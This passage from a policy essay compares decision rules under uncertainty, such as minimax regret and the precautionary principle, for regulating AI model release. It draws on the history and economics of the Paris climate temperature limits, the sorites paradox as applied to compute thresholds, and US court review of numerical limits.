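Once we know that p cannot exceed 5%, restriction becomes the best choice under both rules. Its lowest expected value is 10, compared with 0 for withholding and −400 for release, and its largest regret is 31.

Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret respond differently to a more pessimistic adviser. If someone credible puts p at 7%, restriction has an expected value of −10 in the worst case, and maxmin expected utility favours withholding. Under minimax regret, the regulator would still restrict the model unless the top of the range rose above 15%, because he also counts the benefits he would lose by withholding a model that was probably safe. Maxmin expected utility gives no weight to the optimistic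 estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that this gives the most extreme view in the range too much power. Minimax regret gives some weight to both ends of the range, which suits a regulator who has to answer for lost benefits as well as for disasters.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe robust satisficing as deciding what outcome would be "good enough" and then finding the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If the regulator wants an expected value of at least $5 billion, restriction achieves it for any p up to 5.5% and release only for p up to 0.95%, while withholding never does. If he wants at least $70 billion, only release can achieve it, and only if p is 0.3% or less, so a demanding standard leads to the riskiest option. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature they reviewed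 on how small a regret counts as small enough, so the decision-maker has to set the standard himself.

Analysts often use computers for this reasoning. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, developed Robust Decision Making, a method that tests policies against many imagined futures. In a study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a mixture of the two. They measured each policy's regret in 1,611 possible futures, each based on a different combination of assumptions. The mixture did best when severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Analysts using this method also search for futures in which the favoured policy fails, and use them to improve it. An AI regulator could similarly look for ways restricted access might go wrong,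 such as a vetted customer leaking the model, and add safeguards before choosing.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper problem with saying that one option succeeds in a "wider" set of circumstances than another. Someone has to measure the sets, and the obvious way is to treat each probability in the range as equally likely, which would bring back the kind of assumption the method was supposed to avoid. They think there may be an answer. The problem doesn't come up in the release example at the $5 billion standard, because restriction succeeds at every probability where release does, and at others too. It would come up if one option succeeded only when the danger was low and the other only when it was high.

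### The case for precaution

Governments have their own tradition for handling scientific uncertainty, the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Wingspread statement, later that decade, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project that quotes both texts, doubts that the principle can settle much about AI while experts disagree so widely about the technology's dangers and benefits.

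Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he says it requires regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. His main argument, which also appears in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that there are risks on every side. For example, releasing a model might help a terrorist, but withholding it might delay a vaccine. A regulator who must avoid every possible harm therefore cannot allow the release, block it or leave the matter undecided.

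But Sunstein defends precaution against catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and some dangers involve uncertainty rather than risk. Only the last is a reason to depart from expected value. Better calculation would help with the first problem, and a limit written into law in advance would help with the second.

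He is more guarded in supporting maximin itself. He thinks it usually makes regulation worse, because eliminating the worst case can cost a great deal, but it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he worries about giving up "miracles", enormous benefits with low or unknown probability. This matters for AI, where some forecasts include both cures for major diseases and human extinction. He calls the end of his 2024 paper a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

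The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, offered more definite conditions in 2006. He considers maximin reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes must also be realistic. In the release example, a million deaths is clearly unacceptable. Whether people care little about the $100 billion benefit depends on what it consists of. They might well give up slightly better office software, but hardly a treatment for a common cancer. If advisers can defend the range from 0.1% to 5%, the regulator has usable information about probabilities, and the first condition no longer holds. Gardiner's conditions therefore support withholding some models, but far fewer than a general fear of the worst case would.

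### Where these rules go wrong

All these rules depend on someone's list of possible outcomes. Suppose another adviser points out that, if the model is withheld, a terrorist might use a foreign model to start an epidemic that the withheld model could have stopped, at a cost of $20 trillion. Withholding now has the worst outcome on the list, so a regulator who follows maximin has to choose something else. Gardiner would answer that the regulator should consider only realistic possibilities. That is sensible, but deciding whether an outcome is realistic involves at least a rough judgement of its probability. People who disagree about the danger of AI will often disagree about which outcomes are realistic too.

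Minimax regret depends on the list of options too. Suppose, again with no probabilities, that a company asks to publish the model for anyone to copy. Publishing would gain $1 trillion if the model is safe and lose $20 trillion if it is hazardous. No cautious official would agree. But adding this option raises the largest regret from withholding the model to $1 trillion, while the largest regret from restricting it stays at $940 billion. Under the minimax regret rule, the regulator should now restrict the model instead of withholding it, because of a proposal he has already dismissed. He could leave reckless proposals off the list, but he would then need a separate reason for calling them reckless.

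Sunstein's charge of paralysis is easier to answer. The Rio wording applies only to cost-effective measures, so it does not forbid everything that carries a risk. Maximin always permits at least one option, because it compares options by their worst cases instead of banning every option that has a bad one. The burden of proof in the Wingspread statement is harder to defend, because a developer can rarely prove that releasing a general-purpose model is safe, and a regulator can rarely prove that withholding it is safe.

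A regulator who uses maxmin expected utility may also make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Consider an example adapted from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Officials know that there is a one-in-three chance that criminals will use a new model for a cyberattack. The remaining two-thirds is divided between a biological attack and no attack, in unknown proportions. The officials can afford to prepare for only one type of attack. If they prepare for a biological attack, things will go well if there is a biological attack or no attack, which has a probability of exactly two-thirds. If they prepare for a cyberattack, the chance that things go well could be anything from one-third to certainty. Under the maxmin rule, they should prepare for a biological attack.

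Then they learn that an attack is coming, but not which type. The chance that it is a cyberattack is now between one-third and one, and the chance that it is biological is between zero and two-thirds. Under the same rule, they should drop their preparations and get ready for a cyberattack. They could have predicted this change from the start, because their choice mattered only if an attack was coming. An official who calculates with one set of probabilities, and updates them correctly, never reverses a plan in this way.

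The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid such reversals by enlarging the set of probabilities until the plan and the later choice agree. In this example the officials would prepare for a cyberattack from the beginning. But they would also have to consider probabilities that contradict the one-in-three figure, the only one they knew. Another solution is to make a plan and commit to it. This gives some support to fixed limits, since a legislature can bind officials to a response before the alarming news arrives. But commitment helps only if the original plan was good, and it prevents officials from responding to news that should change their minds.

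### Low-regret proposals for AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI systems. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded the next month with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations.

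The probabilities are in dispute. According to the IFP report, Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had put AI progress on a faster trend, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that observers interpret the growing use of AI in AI research in opposite ways. In a pilot survey, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked eight forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" how likely rapid acceleration would be under various hypothetical test results. Such a survey is a good way to find out where people disagree, but a panel of 18 cannot settle the probability.

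Fist and Khan's group therefore choose measures by five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

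The criterion about cost is close to minimax regret. One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. If AI turns out to be harmless, the most the government can regret is the $84 million, minus the value of the centre's other work. If the centre's work reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 12,000, the money would be well spent. The government can see that this is a good bet without knowing the probability of disaster, but it needs some reason to think the centre would make a difference.

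Other recommendations fit the "low-regret" label less well. Stricter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment cost the sellers money whether or not the danger is real. They could also make China less willing to agree on the joint guidelines that the report recommends elsewhere. Someone who already wants the controls for military reasons may not regret them, but someone who thinks rivalry with China is the main danger could regret them a great deal. Whether a policy is low-regret therefore depends on which futures are considered, and the list used here leans towards those in which a longer American lead makes everyone safer.

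Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, fairly describes the recommendations as giving governments, especially the American one, more options later (*Import AI 468*, 2026). In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and their colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. Their definition of pacing still includes a threshold. The government would specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and if that line were crossed, it would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI. They want the testing centre to draft such thresholds now, but they do not think today's level of automation justifies acting on them. Even if a threshold were crossed, officials would only begin to consider whether to act.

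Robustness clearly supports this kind of preparation. Whether it also supports a binding limit depends on how much people would lose from the limit if the danger turned out to be small. Compulsory tests at a few million dollars a model would cost little in any of the futures above. Restricting access to models that failed, until the developer fixed them, would sacrifice more of the benefits, but could still be justified, as restriction was in the example. A permanent ban is much harder to justify this way. Advisers would need to be able to defend a high probability of hazard, or the benefits would have to be ones that people could easily do without.

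Cheap preparation is enough only if officials will have time to use it. IFP warns that automated research could speed up AI quickly and with little warning, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Weitzman's objection to waiting and correcting course later also applies here. These are good reasons to set some binding responses in advance, especially temporary ones such as restricting access until tests are complete.

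Robustness is much less useful for deciding exactly where such a rule should begin. In the release example, with 0.1% as the lowest estimate, minimax regret favours restriction whether the highest estimate is 1% or 15%. This strengthens the case for restriction, because people who disagree widely about the danger can all accept it. But it gives them no reason to start restricting models at one level of danger rather than at another nearby.

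## The guardrail approach in climate policy

Climate negotiators have already had to choose an exact limit without agreed probabilities. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every government promised to hold global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. Neither number came from a welfare calculation, and economists have argued since then about whether one would support them.

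### How 2°C became the limit

William Nordhaus, the economist who later disputed Weitzman's dismal theorem, was the first person to suggest a 2°C limit. In papers from 1975 and 1977, he proposed keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. He reasoned that past climates had differed by about 5°C and that the world was already near the warm end, so a further rise of more than 2 or 3°C would make it warmer than at any time in several hundred thousand years. Nordhaus cited no data and called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory" (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010, *Three Views of Two Degrees*). Antarctic ice cores later supported his guess about past temperatures.

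In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases gave a different reason for the same number. It expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to increase rapidly above 2°C. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* reports that the group also considered limits on sea-level rise and carbon dioxide concentration. According to The Conversation's *Why is climate change's 2 degrees Celsius of warming limit so important*, the group rated 1°C as the safest limit but probably unrealistic. Even then, 2°C was a compromise between safety and what seemed achievable.

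The German government's advisory council on global change (WBGU) worked out the number more carefully for the first UN climate conference, held in Berlin. Its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) starts from the coldest and warmest average global temperatures of the geological period that shaped today's ecosystems, 10.4°C in the last ice age and 16.1°C in the warm period before it. The council widened this range by 0.5°C at each end, to between 9.9°C and 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, 1.3°C below the upper end. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C, so the limit came to 2°C above the pre-industrial level.

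The council had no special evidence for a margin of exactly half a degree. With no margin, the same calculation gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5°C, and with a margin of one degree it gives 2.5°C. The ice cores gave a reason for a limit near this level, but the exact figure depended on the council's choice of a round number for the margin. Similar reasoning about AI would put a limit slightly above the abilities of models that society has already lived with.

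WBGU also set a limit on costs. It assumed that society could bear spending at most 5% of gross world product on adapting to climate change and repairing the damage, and judged that warming of 0.2°C a decade would cost about that much. Working backwards from these limits, it calculated that the world could release just under 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon in total, and could stay within that by cutting emissions by almost 1% a year for more than 150 years. If emissions instead kept growing for another 25 years or so, they would then have to fall by about 40% within a few years. The council called the exercise a thought experiment. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, illustrated the method in 2001 and added a limit on the speed of cuts, assuming that reducing emissions by more than 4% a year would be too painful.

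Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who later chaired the council, persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, to support the limit. EU ministers adopted it in 1996. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments took note of a nonbinding accord "recognizing the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. A year later in Cancún, they agreed to review the goal and consider strengthening it to 1.5°C. AirClim (2025) describes the considerations behind that review. In Paris, governments put both figures into a treaty.

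The phrase "the scientific view" overstated the scientific support for the 2°C target. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues found that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as safe. They describe the target as a political consensus about what policymakers considered achievable and tolerable.

### How a guardrail works

Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor think this was a sensible way to choose. Under their "guardrail approach", governments start by working out what people must do to avoid the most extreme damage, what that would cost and whether it is feasible. They rule out any path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe before comparing the rest to find the best one.

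Suppose a government can cut emissions slowly, steadily or very rapidly, and scientists disagree about the risks. The figures in this example are invented, and costs are given as shares of the century's income.

| Cuts | Cost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 2% to 20% |
| Steady | 2% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Very rapid | 12% | 0.1% to 0.8% |

A government that refuses to accept more than a 1% chance of catastrophe rules out slow emissions cuts. It then prefers steady cuts to very rapid ones, which cost far more and add little safety. It does not need to know whether the risk from slow cuts is 2% or 20%, because both exceed the limit. An official who maximised expected welfare would need to know both that risk and how bad the catastrophe would be. He would choose steady cuts over slow ones if a catastrophe cost more than 56% of income on the lowest estimates of risk, or more than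 about 5% on the highest. The two methods often recommend the same policy, but the guardrail requires people to agree on less.

According to Stern and colleagues, the guardrail approach is how more than 190 countries could support the Paris limits without agreeing on the probabilities, the value of future lives or how much damage each degree would do. They needed only convincing evidence that warming above 2°C carried a significant probability of disaster and that they could avoid it at moderate cost. Costs and feasibility also help explain why negotiators had mostly shifted to 1.5°C by the 2021 Glasgow conference. In 2018 the IPCC had reported that 2°C was much riskier than 1.5°C, and advances in technology were making deeper emissions cuts cheaper.

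Stern and his co-authors think expected-utility maximisation would be an unsound basis for the target even with better data. The world was last 3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times about three million years ago, so economists have no relevant experience for estimating the probabilities. They are least able to describe the catastrophic outcomes, which matter most. Even if the probabilities were known, the expected loss might not be finite, as in Weitzman's theorem. The standard models also assume a single representative person with fixed preferences, but governments have to reach agreement among people with different beliefs, whose tastes (for meat, for example) may change with policy.

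These are good reasons to doubt a single optimal temperature, but a guardrail also depends on uncertain numbers, because somebody has to decide which probability of disaster is too high and which cost is moderate. Estimates of the cost of meeting the 1.5°C target run from 0.5% to 6% of GDP in 2030. A government that considered 2% affordable and 6% ruinous could not tell from this range whether it could afford the target. Stern and colleagues also acknowledge that adding a temperature limit to an economic model shows the best way to meet the limit, but not what the limit should be.

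### Edge, optimum or focal point

Supporters of the 2°C target have understood it in different ways. *Three Views of Two Degrees* distinguishes a "catastrophe view", a "cost-benefit view" and a "focal point view", and defends only the last.

On the catastrophe view, warming is safe up to 2°C and dangerous beyond it. The view draws on the mathematics of systems that change only slightly as pressure on them grows, until they reach a tipping point and change abruptly. The paper's main example is a system of Atlantic currents that warms the surrounding regions and could break down if enough fresh water flowed into the ocean. Expert estimates of the probability of a breakdown this century ranged from 0 to 80%, while simulations suggested that the currents would survive if warming stayed below 2.5°C. The projected economic harm was modest. The extra sea-level rise, for instance, would cost Europe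 about $670 million a year. But evidence on the long-term melting of ice, taken at face value, justified returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that the risk to the currents suggests a limit above 2°C, while the risk from melting ice suggests one far below it.

Their estimate of the harm from a breakdown is too narrow to be reassuring, because it covers mostly European industries and leaves out weather changes in the southern hemisphere. But later research supports their doubts about a single threshold. *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* (Sureth, Kalkuhl and colleagues, 2023) cites an assessment that four or five of the 15 or 16 known tipping elements in the climate system are likely to tip at only 1.5°C of warming. If there are many thresholds at different temperatures, staying below 2°C avoids some of them but not others.

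The cost-benefit view treats 2°C as the point where further emissions cuts would cost more than they saved. The European Commission defended the limit this way in 2005, but its own figures did not support 2°C as the optimum. It quoted damage of up to 2% of world GDP from 2.5°C of warming. Jaeger and Jaeger estimate from this that tightening the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would save about 0.5% of GDP in 2100 and cost only 0.07%. With a gain that large, the optimum would be much lower, perhaps 1°C or even 0.5°C, though discounting future damage could push it back above 2°C. The Stern Review, a British government report of 2006, found that action on climate would cost about 1% of GDP and avoid losses of 5 to 20%, which shows that action is worthwhile but not how much warming to allow.

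In Thomas Schelling's game theory, a focal point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If a dozen strangers would each win a million dollars by meeting in Paris at noon, without having arranged a place, many would go to the Eiffel Tower. Jaeger and Jaeger explain how 2°C could serve as a focal point by comparing it to the speed limit of 50 km/h in many European cities. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and one of 100 would be too dangerous, but safety alone gives no reason to choose 50 over 47 or 53. Fifty is easy to remember, and a uniform limit prevents more accidents than separate limits for skilled and unskilled drivers would. Officials can study the accidents and change the limit later.

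This view explains the history, including the half-degree margin of 1995, better than the other two. It also shows that the evidence has to rule out the equivalents of 10 and 100. However, the paper also claims that 2 is a much better focal point than 1.5, and within eleven years negotiators had largely moved to 1.5. Evidence about danger and cost evidently mattered more than the roundness of the number.

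The comparison with traffic is weaker on enforcement. A speed limit applies to each driver, and the police can fine anyone who ignores it, but a temperature limit doesn't specify how much any country must cut. The Paris example also differs, because the strangers all want to meet, whereas a country might prefer to keep burning coal while others cut back. Jaeger and Jaeger reply that a low-emission economy could be just as prosperous, so some countries can go first without losing out. They cite a detailed study of Germany, but a study of one rich country is weak evidence for the whole world.

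### Calculating the right temperature

Nordhaus himself later moved from a limit to an optimum. In 2018 his economic model of climate change, DICE, put the optimal level of warming at over 3°C in 2100 and found a 1.5°C limit "essentially infeasible". The optimum depends heavily on the model's estimate of damage, which is 2.1% of GDP at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. Damage in DICE rises with the square of the temperature, so it would be about 0.9% at 2°C. Holding warming to 2°C instead of 3°C therefore saves only about 1.2% of GDP a year, which a fairly modest cost of cutting emissions would outweigh. Stern and colleagues consider such damage estimates untenable, because at 4°C or more people would have to abandon many parts of the world.

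Other economists have used the same kind of model and found the Paris limits to be optimal. Coppens and Venmans (2025), in *The welfare properties of climate targets*, list Glanemann and colleagues (2020) among several studies that find an optimum around 1.5 to 2°C. One reason is the assumption that heat slows economic growth as well as reducing output in a given year. If warming takes 0.1 percentage points off annual growth, output after 80 years is almost 8% lower. Moore and Diaz let temperature affect growth in DICE, and the best policy then kept warming below 2°C. Hänsel and colleagues reached a similar result with higher damage estimates, newer climate science and experts' views on how to value the future.

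Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, thinks the evidence contradicts the assumption that a warmer climate permanently slows growth, so he rejects it. In *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2022), he asks whether the targets are worth their cost rather than looking for an optimum. In 2100, meeting the 2°C target would cost about 3.8% of GDP and bring benefits of 2.8%. Meeting the 1.5°C target would cost 5.6% and bring benefits of about 3.1%. These benefits assume that the world would otherwise warm by 4.8°C, which Tol considers unrealistically hot. If it would otherwise warm by 3.9°C, the benefits fall to 1.8% for the 2°C target and 2.2% for the 1.5°C target. He concludes that the targets are worth their cost only if people are very averse to risk and discount the future at a low rate.

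But the gap between costs and benefits is small compared with the errors that Tol himself describes. He reports that published estimates of climate damage are 63% too low on average because they omit some sectors. If his 2.8% is likewise only 37% of the true benefit, the true benefit would be about 7.6%, and the 2°C target would easily pass a cost-benefit test. However, he also expects badly designed policies to easily double the costs, which would bring them to about 7.6% too. His figures are a strong objection to the claim that 2°C is obviously the optimum, but a weaker objection to a guardrail, because its purpose is to avoid disasters that such estimates mostly leave out. Someone who supports the limits for that reason is buying insurance, and should say how much of the 3.8% or 5.6% cost is for that insurance.

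### The cost of a badly designed limit

Two limits that allow the same warming in 2100 can have very different costs. Coppens and Venmans compare such limits on the assumption that the temperature target is right. They set the climate damage in their model so that the best policy results in exactly 1.5°C or 2°C of warming in 2100. Then they remove the damage, impose a limit instead and find the cheapest way to meet it. The table gives the welfare lost by 2100, compared with the best policy, in trillions of dollars. "Overshoot" means that the world may exceed the limit for a time if it returns by 2100. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap.

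| Limit on | Loss at 1.5°C | Loss at 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Temperature, with overshoot | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Temperature, no overshoot | 23.1 | 4.9 |
| Radiative forcing, with overshoot | 22.8 | 6.3 |
| Radiative forcing, no overshoot | impossible | 2.5 |

Temperature limits that allow overshoot do badly at 1.5°C because they encourage delay. Discounting makes distant costs look small, so the modelled policy postpones emissions cuts and relies on removing vast amounts of carbon dioxide from the air near the end of the century, without counting the damage that the extra heat does in the meantime. A strict temperature limit, by contrast, would require emissions to fall so steeply by 2030 that companies would scrap a great deal of usable equipment. A limit on total emissions avoids both problems and comes very close to the best policy.

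Planners can avoid much of the loss by also counting damage below the limit. When Coppens and Venmans included fairly mild damage alongside the 1.5°C target with overshoot, the loss fell from $12.7 trillion to $4 trillion. Sureth and colleagues recommend this combination for environmental limits generally. Governments would maximise the welfare they could measure, while a fixed limit guarded against catastrophes whose probabilities nobody knows. Critics are right that a rigid limit can waste a great deal, but most of the waste in this case comes from limiting the wrong quantity or treating everything below the limit as harmless.

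### False precision and feasibility

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel urged governments to abandon the 2°C target. Victor told National Geographic that the target was "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance", since it was out of reach and poorly connected to the damage people were doing. He and Kennel wanted to replace it with "vital signs" such as the concentration of greenhouse gases and the heat content of the oceans. In a reply to critics, *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), they added that goals should reflect what firms and governments can deliver.

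For *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming*, Pidcock (2014) asked climate scientists about the proposal. Stefan Rahmstorf, who defends the target, said that the arguments "don't hold water", according to Eco-Business' *Ditch UN temperature target for global warming, study says*, and others still thought 2°C was the best goal for the Paris talks. Victor and Kennel argued that air temperatures had barely risen since 1998, but temperatures have risen a good deal since they wrote, which weakens that argument. They were right that governments control emissions more directly than temperature, and the low cost of a limit on total emissions supports their case. But if governments had half a dozen vital signs to choose from, they could always point to the one that looked best.

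Other critics accept the idea of a limit but think 2°C is too high. NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* reports evidence that 2°C of warming would kill most coral reefs and raise seas by more than three feet. A single limit can mislead people into thinking that 1.9°C is safe.

The objection that the target is infeasible has become stronger. In Scientific American's *Little Chance to Restrain Global Warming to 2 Degrees, Critic Argues*, the policy researcher Oliver Geden complained that politicians were pressing scientists to make 2°C look feasible by assuming that later generations would remove carbon dioxide from the air. The results above support him, because large removals late in the century appear mainly when the limit allows overshoot and are almost absent from the best policy. A 2017 article from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO concluded that the Paris goal was feasible in a model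 but not in practice.

Jaeger and Jaeger had already argued that overshooting 2°C would be no argument against the limit, just as speeding is no argument against speed limits. That is fair when people could obey and choose not to, but not when obeying has become impossible or ruinous, because a guardrail has to be achievable at an acceptable cost.

### Passing 1.5°C

In November 2026 the average global temperature was 2.05°C above the pre-industrial level, the first month on record above 2°C. An unusually strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, added to the effect of greenhouse gases, according to The Straits Times' *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C* (2026). Warming averaged 1.57°C over the first eleven months of the year (Al Jadeed, 2026). Neither figure breaches the Paris limits, which apply to long-term warming, as WAM's *Global temperatures exceed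 2°C above pre-industrial levels for first time in November* (2026) explains for the monthly record. Long-term warming is about 1.4°C.

Few people now expect warming to stop at 1.5°C. Newsbomb's *Copernicus* (2026) reports that in September the UN Environment Programme said the world would miss the goal, and that the challenge was to deal with the overshoot instead of avoiding it. The UN has called this a "moral failure" by governments. Engadget's *We just crossed an ominous global warming threshold* (2026) reports that the annual climate conference in November still ended in disagreement, and that richer countries refused more ambitious policies. The approach of the limit has not led to an emergency response.

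Tol predicted a worse problem for the limit's supporters. If they describe 1.5°C as the edge of catastrophe and the world passes it without an obvious disaster, the public may stop believing them. Supporters who instead presented it as a guardrail can consistently say that the risk was already rising at 1.4°C and will be higher at 1.6°C, so every tenth of a degree is still worth avoiding. That is true, but the same argument would apply without any limit, and a government that has already broken one promise may not find it very pressing.

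Under the guardrail approach, a limit should be kept only if it is achievable at an acceptable cost, which is now a reason to give up a strict 1.5°C limit. Coppens and Venmans conclude that avoiding any overshoot is neither politically feasible nor desirable, given the equipment that companies would have to scrap. The 1.5°C limit can still serve as a temperature to return to by 2100, provided that governments also limit total emissions so that they don't delay all action until the end of the century.

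The limits may still have changed behaviour. AirClim sees significant evidence that the 2°C limit influenced national targets and policies, and countries with net-zero targets accounted for 90% of global emissions by 2021. The plans that governments submitted before Paris implied warming of 3°C or more within a century. Current estimates are for 2.7°C by 2100, which is still above the 2°C limit and a tenth of a degree higher than a year ago. Cheaper technology may explain much of the improvement since the pre-Paris plans.

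## Why draw a sharp line through a gradual risk

The Paris limits share a weakness with almost every numerical limit on a gradual risk. If warming of 1.6°C is only slightly worse than 1.5°C, it is hard to see why 1.5°C is the right place to stop. Critics can say the same about a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They can point out that a model trained with very little compute is safe, and argue that adding a single FLOP never makes a safe model dangerous. Any exact limit treats two models that differ by a single FLOP as if one were safe and the other dangerous, so these critics would conclude that no exact limit can be right.

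### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers have known about this kind of reasoning since the 4th century BC, when Eubulides is supposed to have applied it to heaps of wheat. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never makes a heap out of something that wasn't one, so a million grains are not a heap either. This is called the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the reasoning works just as well in reverse. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

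The claim about single FLOPs has the same problem. It would imply that no model is dangerous, however large. Applied in reverse, it would imply that if any model is dangerous, so is one trained with a single FLOP. It would also rule out case-by-case regulation, since an official who judges each model separately still has to call some safe and others dangerous.

Most philosophers therefore reject the claim that one more unit never makes the difference, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff, 1997) adds that rejecting the claim doesn't fully solve the puzzle. Some philosophers think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can discover the number. Supervaluationists think the word "heap" leaves the number open. On their view, there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and a statement is true if it is true under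 all of them. "A heap begins somewhere between one grain and a million" is therefore true, but "a heap begins at exactly 73 grains" is not.

The second view suits legislation well because it allows that regulators should draw a line somewhere between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP even if there is no particular number at which they should draw it. A limit can therefore be justified even if no exact point is special. The view that there is a hidden exact boundary also gives regulators a reason to leave a margin. If people cannot locate the boundary, they can be sure that a model is safe only when slightly riskier models are also safe.

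A gradual risk also differs from a heap, because each small step adds some danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that every 1% increase in compute adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack. Each step then adds $100 million in expected cost. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP takes about 231 steps, which together add 2.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack and $23 billion to the expected cost. A careful official could compare the cost of each step with its benefit and stop at the right time. But people often don't pay much attention to each small shift, according to a post on slippery slopes at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. A limit set in advance gives someone a reason to stop and add up the risk from all the steps.

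### Why a line, why here and why this number

A legislator who proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to explain why there should be a line at all, why it should be in this region, and why it should be at exactly this number. She needs a different kind of reason for each.

The law has to draw a line somewhere because a company either has a legal duty or doesn't. Fennell (2024), in *Lumps and Lapses in Tort Law*, compares much of law to "thresholding", the process that turns a greyscale image into black and white. Even without a numerical threshold, a law that forbade the release of "unreasonably dangerous" models would require an official or a judge to decide which models those were. Endicott (2009), in *Vagueness and Legal Theory*, argues that vague laws leave such decisions to the discretion of whoever applies them.

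Evidence can place the threshold somewhere between models that people have used for years without serious harm and models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests or that nobody knows how to test. Within that range, convenience may be enough reason to choose a particular number, such as a power of ten, which is easy to remember and agree on. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is similar. There are biological reasons for a limit at about that stage, but setting it at a whole number of days is mostly a convenience.

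Legislators should admit from the start that nothing special happens at 10^25, so showing this is a weak objection to the threshold. A stronger objection would show that the evidence supports a very wide range of thresholds. If the reasons fit any number from 10^24 to 10^27, and the lower figure would cover a hundred companies while the upper one would cover none, then choosing 10^25 because it is round would settle an important question by convenience. Convention should decide the number only when the remaining candidates would have similar results.

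Where to draw the line depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. The legal scholar Adam Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines having to say where "tall" begins in a row of a hundred women, without knowing whether the purpose is to reach a top shelf or to play professional basketball. Similarly, a legislature can't say how much compute makes a model "dangerous" without knowing what the label would require of the developer, but it can say how much compute should oblige a developer to pay $5 million for tests.

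### How US courts review a number

American judges treat numerical limits in much the same way. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and since a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety they have expected an agency to connect its choice to the evidence. In WorldCom v. FCC (2001), companies objected to the exact levels of competition at which the Federal Communications Commission relaxed its price rules for local telephone carriers. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the levels, holding that the commission had only to choose a reasonable threshold and explain how it served the commission's aims, not find the best one with "pinpoint precision".

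The same court threw out a different number in Comcast v. FCC (2009). The commission had barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers, and had not taken proper account of competition from satellite television. The market had changed, and the commission's reasons no longer supported a limit near 30%, so nobody needed to show that 31% would have been better. An AI agency could probably defend a threshold of 10^25 against a challenger who preferred 2 × 10^25. The threshold would be harder to defend if the agency ignored evidence that much smaller models had become just as capable.

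Congress has more freedom than an agency to choose where a line falls. In a 1928 dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a line is necessary but there is no logical way to fix it exactly, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". The Supreme Court took a similar view of economic legislation in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993). But judges defer partly because they know less about the subject than the people who chose the number, so a limit that courts uphold may still be a poor one.

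### Rules and standards

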